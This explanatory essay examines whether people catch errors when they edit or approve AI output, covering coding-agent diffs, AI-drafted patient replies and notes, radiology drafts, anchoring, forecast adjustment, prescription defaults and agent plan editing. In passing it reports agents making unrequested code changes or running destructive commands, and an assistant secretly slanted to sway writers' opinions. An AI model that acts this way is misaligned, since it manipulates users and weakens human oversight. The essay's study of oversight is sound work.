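Coding agents can change many files without waiting for a programmer to pause, then present a *diff*, which shows the lines they removed and added. METR reported that by February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of all *commits* (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 12.4% of 331 surveyed developers at Microsoft described new kinds of work centred on building for agents and directing them. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to developers.

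A programmer who sees grey text is in the middle of writing a line and has some idea of what should come next, so she can compare the suggestion with her own plan. She can edit a diff too, but an agent may have made dozens of decisions before she sees any of them, so in effect she defers all her checking until the end. She may also have been thinking about something else. In METR's later experiment, some developers worked on unrelated tasks while they waited, and some ran several agents at once.

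Unexpected changes also become harder to find. One developer in the 2025 trial complained of "weird changes in other parts of the code" that took time to find and remove. Pilots had similar trouble noticing when automation did more than they had asked. A diff lists such additions, but it doesn't show what the agent should have included and left out, such as a security check. Correcting a line by hand may also be only part of the repair if the agent has relied on that line in other files.

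Passing tests can give false reassurance, as they did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. An agent may also have run commands while preparing its changes. Rejecting the diff restores the old code, but not a database that those commands deleted.

Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents and autocomplete than from the chat assistant in their experiment, though they haven't tested this. Some of their participants spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions and rewriting it, and that effort may have helped them understand the task. Autocomplete requires no question, and an agent may need only one for a whole set of changes.

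## Do clinicians find the errors in drafts they can edit?

A patient may act on a doctor's reply as soon as it arrives, whereas a programmer can test code before anyone depends on it. Many patients now write to their doctors through a *patient portal*, a secure website linked to their medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Health systems have therefore begun using language models to draft replies.

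In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of AI-drafted replies at Stanford. One model sorted each incoming message by topic, such as test results or medications. Another wrote a reply based on the message, a few details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with two buttons, "start with draft" and "start blank reply". If she started with the draft, she could edit any part of it or send it unchanged.

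### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two overlooked emergencies. Of those two, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

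In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft without correcting the error.

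In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, the problem could be worse in a clinic, where serious errors are probably rarer than four in 18 drafts. Hu and colleagues summarise an earlier test with invented cancer patients, in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

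The physicians may, however, have read less carefully because no real patient could come to harm in the simulation. All of them also worked from drafts, and some might have missed the ketoacidosis even when writing their own reply. The simulation therefore shows that editing is a weak safeguard, but not that the drafts made care worse.

### Writing, editing and instructing

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts that doctors revised with replies that doctors wrote themselves. Nine ophthalmologists at two branches of an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three different doctors answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited an AI draft directly, and one could change the draft only by typing instructions to the AI. Two other doctors then rated each of the 432 answers without knowing how it had been produced.

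| | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctors changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The doctors left most drafts unchanged, yet the answers that began as drafts got significantly better ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety than those written from scratch. Many of the drafts may have needed no changes, so a low edit rate is not in itself a sign of poor care. The ratings have a weakness, though, because the answers written from scratch were about a quarter as long. Raters could often have guessed which they were, and a longer answer has more room to be complete. Patients did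 not rate the answers, and they might have preferred the shorter ones.

Sharma and colleagues' experiment shows that doctors sometimes notice a problem in a draft and leave it. One draft told patients they could take a "head bath" one week after surgery. The doctor reviewing it would have said two weeks, but he left the advice in because it was "not completely wrong". He said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. Others admitted skipping small corrections when an answer seemed good enough. The experiment gives no catch rate, because the researchers planted no errors.

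Leaving such advice in place isn't always a mistake. Another doctor pointed out that surgeons answer the same question differently, and that a hospital would want them all to follow one guideline. The patient loses nothing if one week is safe, but if two weeks is the right advice for that patient, the doctor knew something useful and didn't pass it on. A third doctor worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking", which may be an example of anchoring.

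The times help explain why doctors let small disagreements go. Editing a draft directly took them about as long as writing an answer from scratch. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each (calculated from the published averages). That is enough time to read 60 words but leaves little to check them. Correcting a draft added about 30 seconds when doctors edited it directly and a minute when they edited it by instruction. The drafts that needed changes may also have been the harder ones.

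Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. The warning is based on estimates of editing work by Seegmiller and colleagues, who analysed 146,000 portal conversations. Sharma and colleagues instead timed doctors in an experiment, where direct editing took about as long as writing from scratch and editing by instruction took longer.

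Although instructing the AI was slower, the doctors rated it the least mentally and physically demanding of the three methods. One said that a sentence he added by hand had to match the AI's grammar and was hard to place, while the AI took care of both. Three doctors who used their phones for one session also preferred giving instructions, because moving a cursor around a small screen was awkward. The lower effort may be why doctors changed more drafts by instruction than by direct editing, though with nine doctors the difference could also reflect a few people's habits.

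In five cases, the AI didn't follow the doctor's instruction correctly. When told to remove the third sentence, for example, it removed the second. The doctors usually noticed such mistakes quickly because the screen showed additions in green and deletions struck through in red, and they could go back to an earlier version. Marking the changes also reduces the need to reread the whole draft after each instruction. Long answers were still tedious, and the 51 changed drafts took 134 instructions in total. Direct editing led to informal phrasing or small mistakes in grammar or punctuation in nine answers, while the answers changed by instruction had none.

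Two doctors corrected the same error differently. A patient had asked whether cataract surgery involves putting a needle in the eye, and the draft wrongly said no. One doctor edited the draft directly, rewriting the sentence to say that some steps do use needles. The other told the AI to "remove the first sentence", which removed the false statement but did not clearly tell the patient the truth.

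### Which drafts clinicians use

Clinicians can also ignore a bad draft, and they ignore most drafts. In Stanford's five-week pilot in the summer of 2023, the 162 clinicians started with the draft in an average of 20% of replies for which one was available. Primary care pharmacists did so 44% of the time, and primary care physicians and other senior clinicians 15%. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in the time spent on replies, but average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of that drop may have had other causes.

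Later studies report different rates of draft use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look through. At a Dutch hospital, clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that they wrote faster when they used a draft but spent longer reading first, so the total time was about the same.

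How much clinicians edit also depends on the setting. Those at the Dutch hospital who made real use of a draft kept about 86% of its text. Hu and colleagues describe another site where clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found that drafts in live pilots nearly always needed edits before sending. In both experiments described above, clinicians left far more drafts unedited. One possible reason is that they had little to add about an invented patient, whereas a real reply has to fit a patient the clinician knows.

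Clinicians appear to filter out many of the bad drafts by discarding them. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the unused ones 0.69. Clinicians seem to have been good at avoiding obvious faults. Incomplete answers, data from another patient and greetings with the wrong name made up a smaller share of the errors in used drafts than in unused ones.

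Subtler errors made up a larger share. They included failing to send a patient for more urgent care and leaving out *safety-net instructions*, which tell a patient which symptoms she should seek help for. Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, since a doctor can spot a wrong name at a glance but has to think about the case to notice a missing warning.

The evidence for the pattern is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so a single error was nearly 3% of the total. The reported increases in the share of subtle errors were all about one percentage point or less, so each could come from one message. A larger share also doesn't mean more errors of that type, because used drafts had far fewer errors overall. A type of error would have to make up about two and a half times its former share to be as common per draft.

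An AI checker identified these errors, and it was not very reliable. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found at least one error in 57 of them, while the checker found errors in 36. They agreed on the exact list of errors in only half the drafts. The checker also assessed the drafts before clinicians edited them, so its counts show which drafts clinicians chose to work from, not which errors reached patients.

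### What a draft leaves out

Those counts aside, omissions are hard to catch because a missing warning gives the doctor nothing to disagree with, whereas a wrong waiting time after surgery conflicts with what she would have said. In the ketoacidosis case, general advice about stomach bugs might look sensible to a doctor who hasn't thought of another diagnosis. To notice the problem, she has to go back to the parent's message, ask what else could explain the symptoms and decide what a complete reply would contain, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save her.

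Chen and colleagues similarly argue that to find an omission, a busy clinician has to go beyond answering the message and apply a checklist or another framework unprompted. Writing from scratch may prompt such a check. One of the ophthalmologists said that when she wrote an answer herself, she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" A polished draft could make her less likely to ask that question.

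But a draft can prevent omissions. The same ophthalmologist found it hard to remember everything on a long list of dos and don'ts, and the raters judged the AI-assisted answers more complete. For routine questions, a draft may remind a doctor of things she would have forgotten. It helps less when the case is unusual and neither the model nor the doctor has considered the missing item.

Doctors add missing information when they notice the gap. The ophthalmologists made 43 additions across the two editing methods, including advice to avoid sunlight and dust. They made more deletions, 63, partly because the drafts were long. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts in the Dartmouth research often skipped follow-up questions. A doctor who sends such a reply may not learn facts that would have changed her advice.

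Omissions also affect *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. Most direct comparisons find that these and similar tools leave out information more often than they invent it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a test of a newer model in which two of 100 clinical summaries contained invented content and 25 left out relevant information.

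The rates depend heavily on the method. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked 565 notes that three commercial scribes had made from 142 consultations. Their software proposed 13,678 possible errors and filtered out the unimportant ones. Two AI models then tried to refute the rest, and 618 remained. Omissions made up 23.1% of these errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits. But omissions make up a smaller share of errors when an audit counts more errors of other kinds. Of the notes Fox and colleagues checked, 15.4% contained an omission, close to the 18% in the one other audit that counted notes.

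TechTarget quotes a clinician who points out that scribes miss body language and hesitation because nobody says them out loud. A clinician who was in the room can add these details if she remembers them when she reviews the note. This gives her an advantage over a doctor answering a portal message, who may know only what the patient has written about the problem.

Clinicians add a lot to AI-drafted notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the final versions. Clinicians inserted 165,939 sentences (about 2.6 per section) and removed 216,199 (about 3.4 per section). The counts don't show whether clinicians added the facts that mattered.

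Clinicians also differ widely in how much they change. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited. Most made moderate changes, but 13.5% changed so much that they had probably restructured whole drafts. Medical specialty didn't significantly explain the difference. One clinician may therefore be more likely to leave an error in a note than another in the same department.

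Hospitals often rely on the signing clinician to judge the quality of the notes, so they can miss the same errors the clinician misses. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians rate the errors in 356 AI notes. More than 80% of the notes had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If a physician overlooked an omission while reviewing a note, her rating would not have reflected it.

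### X-ray reports and wrong advice

Radiologists editing a draft report can check it against the image on the screen beside it. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), radiologists completed 30 reports from simulated AI drafts, some with deliberate errors, and 29 from an ordinary template. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template. That is about eight errors in total against 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average for the drafts also combines planted errors that radiologists left in with errors they made themselves, so it doesn't measure how many of the planted errors they caught.

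Drafts have also saved radiologists time in daily work. In a study of 23,960 X-rays by Huang and colleagues, radiologists took 159.8 seconds on average with drafts and 189.2 seconds without, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency*. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that clinical accuracy did not fall. These results are more encouraging than those of the simulation with patient messages, but the study planted no errors, so it is hard to know how radiologists would respond to a serious mistake in a draft.

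How clinicians review drafts may change as they get used to them. In another study, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays, and the share of AI reports they approved without changes rose over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers interpreted this as growing confidence. That confidence would be useful if the radiologists had learned when the drafts were reliable, but they would also have approved more reports unchanged if they had started to check less.

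Even experienced radiologists sometimes follow a wrong suggestion when they have the image in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI and were free to reject. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

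Training in the limits of AI doesn't prevent this either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These physicians named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those offered error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points.

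The physicians in this trial wrote their own answers, so wrong advice can do harm even when nobody starts from a draft. But both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without AI. A system that is usually right could still improve their work overall while making it worse in the cases where the system is wrong.

A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors had copied an AI's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. If doctors had regularly adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes would probably have looked different. But comparing whole sets of notes could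 easily miss a few cases in which a doctor accepted a serious mistake. In Biro's simulation, 19 of the 20 physicians missed the mistake in at least one of only four drafts that contained one.

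## Does the freedom to edit make people judge for themselves?

Some of the doctors in the patient-message simulation edited faulty drafts without correcting the serious errors in them. This casts some doubt on the main argument for editable suggestions. The argument is roughly that a reviewer who can answer only yes or no can decide whether a proposal looks acceptable without forming a view of her own. If she can also change the proposal, she has a reason to ask what she would have done herself, and any difference between her answer and the machine's gives her something to check.

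Researchers can test this argument. If a person judges for herself, her final version shouldn't depend on the draft she started from. Suppose an agent drafts an email offering a customer a 5% discount, and on another day drafts the same email with 15%. A sales manager who works out what the company can afford will send the same figure both times, say 10%. A manager who starts from the number on the screen and adjusts it until it seems reasonable might send 7% the first time and 12% the second.

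The second manager is anchoring on the draft. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman coined the term in a 1974 paper, where they showed that even an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates. Later experiments found a weaker effect in experts. A draft usually contains real information, so moving towards it can be sensible. Anchoring does harm when the draft is wrong and the person corrects it only partly or not at all.

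### Correcting a machine's grammar

*Parsers* are programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. They link each word to the word it depends on and label the relation, usually after a *tagger* has marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In "you need help", for example, the software might wrongly treat "help" as a verb. Researchers often make the answer keys for testing parsers by having people correct a parser's output, because this is quicker than starting from nothing.

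Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether such corrections are independent of the parser. Their annotators were five MIT students who had studied linguistics, trained for two months and then spent five months on a similar project. For each of 360 sentences, the researchers randomly assigned the five students different jobs. One analysed the sentence from scratch, and another corrected that analysis. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. The fifth later judged the three finished versions. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced what they were correcting. They had to delete a # sign from each line they fully agreed with, so they couldn't approve a line by ignoring it.

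The finished versions depended heavily on where they had started:

| What the reviewer corrected | Words on which the result matched Turbo | Words on which the result matched RBG |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's analysis | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's analysis | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the version that began with a person, but each scored clearly better against the version that people had made by correcting its output. Reviewers changed Turbo's analysis of about 11% of the words, whereas the version that began with a person differed from Turbo's on about 18%. Turbo's apparent error rate was therefore 39% lower when the answer key came from its own corrected output, and RBG's was 32% lower. For the simpler job of marking nouns, verbs and so on, the apparent error rate fell by about half for both taggers. Each parser also scored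 better against the other parser's corrected output than against the version that began with a person, probably because the two programs produced some of the same analyses and reviewers left them unchanged.

Not all of those choices were mistakes, because some sentences have more than one defensible analysis. When the versions differed, the judges preferred the one a person had started in 57% to 64% of cases, and the corrected parser output in the rest, which was more than a third. The comparison also slightly favors the human version, because two people had worked on it and only one on each of the others. But that can't explain why each parser matched its own corrected output best, because each parser's output had been corrected by one person.

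In 1993, the researchers behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of analysed sentences, reported an earlier experiment on the same kind of work. Annotators who corrected a tagger's output were faster and did better work than those who started from scratch. They also agreed with each other on 96.5% of words, compared with 92.8% for those who started from scratch. Berzak and colleagues point out that some of this agreement may be spurious, because two people who correct the same draft may both be influenced by it. For the same reason, when two employees review the same agent's email, their agreement may be weak evidence that the email is right.

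### Forecasts that people may adjust

Most people like being able to edit. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's reluctance to use forecasting software once they know it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. More accurate participants earned more. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 points on average.

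When participants had to take the model's forecasts as they were or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, 76% did. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
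| Up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

An adjustment of two points can do little to correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. Yet it attracted almost as many people as an adjustment of ten, and those who had it didn't use all of it. They seem to have cared much more about having some say in the result than about how much they had.

In these experiments, the people who could adjust the model did better than those who couldn't, but mainly because more of them used it. Their adjustments were not the reason. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made 818 people use the model for their first ten forecasts. Those who could adjust it freely did significantly worse than those who had to leave it alone, while those with a ten-point limit did about as well as the model. Participants then chose a method for another ten forecasts. People who relied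 on their own judgment were off by 24.5 points on average, and those who adjusted the model freely were off by 20.3. The average was 18.2 for people who left the model alone and 17.9 for those who adjusted it within the limit. (They chose their own methods, so these groups may have differed in other ways.)

The right to edit could help or harm the oversight of agents. It raised acceptance, which helped because the model was better than the people using it. If an agent's proposals were worse than what its user would have done, the same right might lead the user to accept more of them. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test a model that was worse than its users. But in a related experiment they offered people the forecasts of another participant with no special expertise. The right to adjust these by up to five points raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%, compared with a rise from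 46% to 69% for the statistical model. People's liking for editable forecasts therefore doesn't seem to depend on who or what made them. A developer could add an Edit button to an agent and find that users were happier and delegated more, but this wouldn't show that they were correcting mistakes.

Experience with editing may also make people less inclined to edit. After the first round of the third experiment, 30% of those who had been free to adjust the model chose to leave the second round entirely to it, compared with 12% of those who had not. Those who had been free to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. However, participants who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own in that round, so they hadn't seen how large their own errors would be. That may be why fewer of them left the second round to the model.

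Anchoring did some good in the first experiment. People who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely gave forecasts that were 8.2 points away from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 points for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Staying close to a reasonable number kept the first group from making very bad guesses, and nobody in it had an average error above 28 points.

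### Large and small corrections

The participants in those experiments had no information about the students that the model lacked. People who edit forecasts at work often have extra information, such as news of a coming sales promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where software made the initial forecast and staff could change it. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, and smaller ones often made forecasts worse.

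*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article about the same companies, suggests why. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so forecasters tend to make one only when they have solid information. Some small changes looked like a "calling card", made to show that the forecaster was doing her job. Others may have been hedges by people who had heard a rumour but didn't quite trust it. At the food company, staff changed 91% of the forecasts. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts, then approve later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

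Larger changes were more often in the right direction, which supports this explanation. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, reports that when staff at the three manufacturers raised a forecast by less than usual, they were right to raise it 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. For larger increases, they were right 74% of the time. Small reductions were right 63% of the time and large ones 79%. The researchers treated the size of a change as a sign of how reliable the forecaster's information was, but they couldn't see that information directly.

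Newer evidence is less favourable to forecasters. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Large reductions tended to help, but there was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. So a large change may be a better sign of independent judgment than a small one, but it doesn't guarantee that the judgment was sound.

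Editing also lets people introduce their own biases. Staff were too optimistic when they raised forecasts, and more than a third of the manufacturers' increases should have been reductions. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' changes lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points, but would have lowered it by more than 20 points if staff had been allowed only to reduce forecasts.

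At the fourth company, a retailer, the increases doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. But many of the staff were entering the amount of stock the shops would need to avoid running out, which is normally higher than the most likely sales. Anyone who wants to learn from the edits people make to an agent's proposals has the same problem, because an edit can look like a mistake when the person was pursuing a different goal. Recording a reason for each change would help. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did it effectively.

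The results for small adjustments are also a reason not to require reviewers to change a suggestion before approving it. Such a rule would probably produce more token edits, and a small change to a forecast is weak evidence that the reviewer compared the forecast with what she knew.

### Default prescriptions

Hospitals have used anchoring on purpose. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may fill in the number of tablets, which she can change. That number is an editable suggestion, though it comes from the hospital's settings rather than from an AI that has assessed the patient.

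*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of such a setting for opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction and overdose. The trial ran from 2016 to 2018 at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York and covered 21,331 patients with a new prescription. At half of the sites, chosen at random, the software filled in 10 tablets. The other sites kept their old settings, usually 30 tablets or blank.

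At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28% to 36%, because doctors were becoming more careful with opioids. After adjustment for differences between the sites, the new default accounted for a modest rise of 7.6 percentage points and a reduction of about two tablets per prescription. Doctors at the sites with the new default still prescribed more than 10 tablets in nearly half of cases, so many of them evidently decided for themselves what the patient needed.

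Another experiment measured the default's influence more directly. According to Physician's Weekly, Montoy and colleagues randomly changed the default at two emergency departments from the usual 12 or 20 tablets to 5, 10, 15 or a blank field. MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing* reports that across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 more tablets prescribed. The figure would have been 0 if doctors had ignored the default and 1 if they had always accepted it, so on this measure their decisions were mostly but not entirely their own. However, Bachhuber and colleagues mention a study in which a default of 10 led to larger prescriptions on average than a default of 12. Perhaps some doctors find a very low default unsuitable and choose their own number, but this is a guess.

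A default can improve care if it suits most patients better than the doctor's habits do. Many patients don't take all their opioid tablets, and leftover tablets can end up with other people, so a lower default is sensible for a typical patient. The default also works when the doctor is too busy to think about the quantity, whereas a prompt to think about it would fail. In the trial as a whole, patients with the lower default were no more likely to need another prescription or visit an emergency department.

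But one default doesn't suit every patient. The new default raised the share of patients who needed another prescription by 4.8 percentage points more among those on stronger opioids than among those on weaker ones, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. Untreated pain may be the reason. The patients on stronger opioids also received slightly more medicine in total over the month. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that hospitals should set different defaults for different drugs, and that some doctors accepted a default that was too low for their patients.

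A blank field removes the anchor and forces the doctor to choose. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* that prescribing fell at one emergency department after the hospital removed the default for its most commonly prescribed opioid. They compared the four months before the change with the four months after, so other causes are possible. In the New York trial, for example, the average prescription fell from 45 tablets to 35 at the sites that kept their old settings. Two earlier studies of removing defaults had mixed results.

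### Writing with a slanted assistant

A prescription has one number to anchor on, but when people write with an AI, its suggestions can influence the whole argument, including sentences they write themselves. In the experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model far weaker than those of 2026. The assistant worked much like code completion, except that writers accepted its suggestions word by word. For one group, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

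Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Yet people with an assistant wrote, on average, 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. About a quarter of them accepted no suggestions at all.

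Convenience explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and still moved it by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The participants' own opinions also seem to have shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. These shifts are small and may not have lasted, since the survey took place shortly after the writing. The researchers also made the assistants strongly one-sided and avoided topics on which people have entrenched views. The effect might be weaker for people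 with firm opinions, or with a typical assistant that has a milder slant.

Few people noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Only 10% of those it agreed with said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those it disagreed with, 30% said so, and about one in five thought it had influenced their argument. Asking people whether they made up their own minds is therefore not a reliable check.

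Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant simply persuaded people with good arguments, because the posts leaned towards its view from the first sentence instead of drifting there gradually. Another possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written in favour of social media concludes that she must rather like it. If so, editing could be more persuasive than approving. A manager who polishes the reasons in an agent's email refusing a refund may come to believe them, while one who clicks Yes has only permitted the email. The experiment can't test this because it had no group that could only approve or reject a finished post.

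### When an edit is more than an adjustment

Edits are most likely to reflect independent judgment when the person knows something the machine doesn't that points to a different answer. A planner who knows that a large customer has cancelled its order has a reason to cut the forecast sharply. A doctor who can see how much pain a patient is in has a reason to overwrite the suggested 10. Without such knowledge, people tend to keep the machine's answer or change it slightly, and the freedom to edit mostly makes them more comfortable with it. Forming a firm view beforehand may also help people judge for themselves, which is why some designs ask them to write down their own answer before they see the machine's.

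An interface could also withhold the draft where it is least reliable. Berzak and colleagues suggest having people review the parts of a sentence on which several parsers agree and analyse the rest from scratch. In their study, the judges compared choices that reviewers had approved with the human version where the two differed. They preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases when only one of the two parsers had made the approved choice, but in only 52% to 58% when both had. Anchoring on a shared answer therefore did much less damage.

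For an agent's email, the software could have two different models draft the message, then leave blank any date, amount or recipient they disagree on. The person would have to look up the missing details but would still save time on the rest. Berzak and colleagues proposed their method without testing it, and it would miss errors that both models make. If both take the delivery date from the same outdated order form, they will agree on the wrong date, and the person will see it in a draft with no blanks.

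## What happens when people edit an agent's plan or its steps?

An agent can show a person a finished email before sending it. At the start of a longer job, such as comparing prices on several websites and putting them in a spreadsheet, the agent can only show a plan, a list of the steps it intends to take. *Plan editing* means changing that list before the agent starts. The person may also be able to change single steps while the agent is working.

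Magentic-UI, the browser agent in the study of aquarium tickets, offers both. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that the agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in ordinary sentences. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps on the screen, or type a message describing changes. The agent then shows the updated plan and starts only when the user accepts it. A plan written as a computer program could describe more complicated procedures, but many users would struggle to read or correct it.

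In their example, an employee asks the agent to book her a shuttle to work. She edits the plan so that it has the right booking link and pick-up spot. While the agent works, she can pause it, change the steps ahead or take over the browser herself, for instance to pick another seat. But when the agent is about to do something risky, she gets an approve-or-deny prompt. The developer labels each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always brings up a prompt, and scrolling never does. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides case by case whether to prompt her. The person therefore has the most freedom to edit at the start and the least when an action could do harm.

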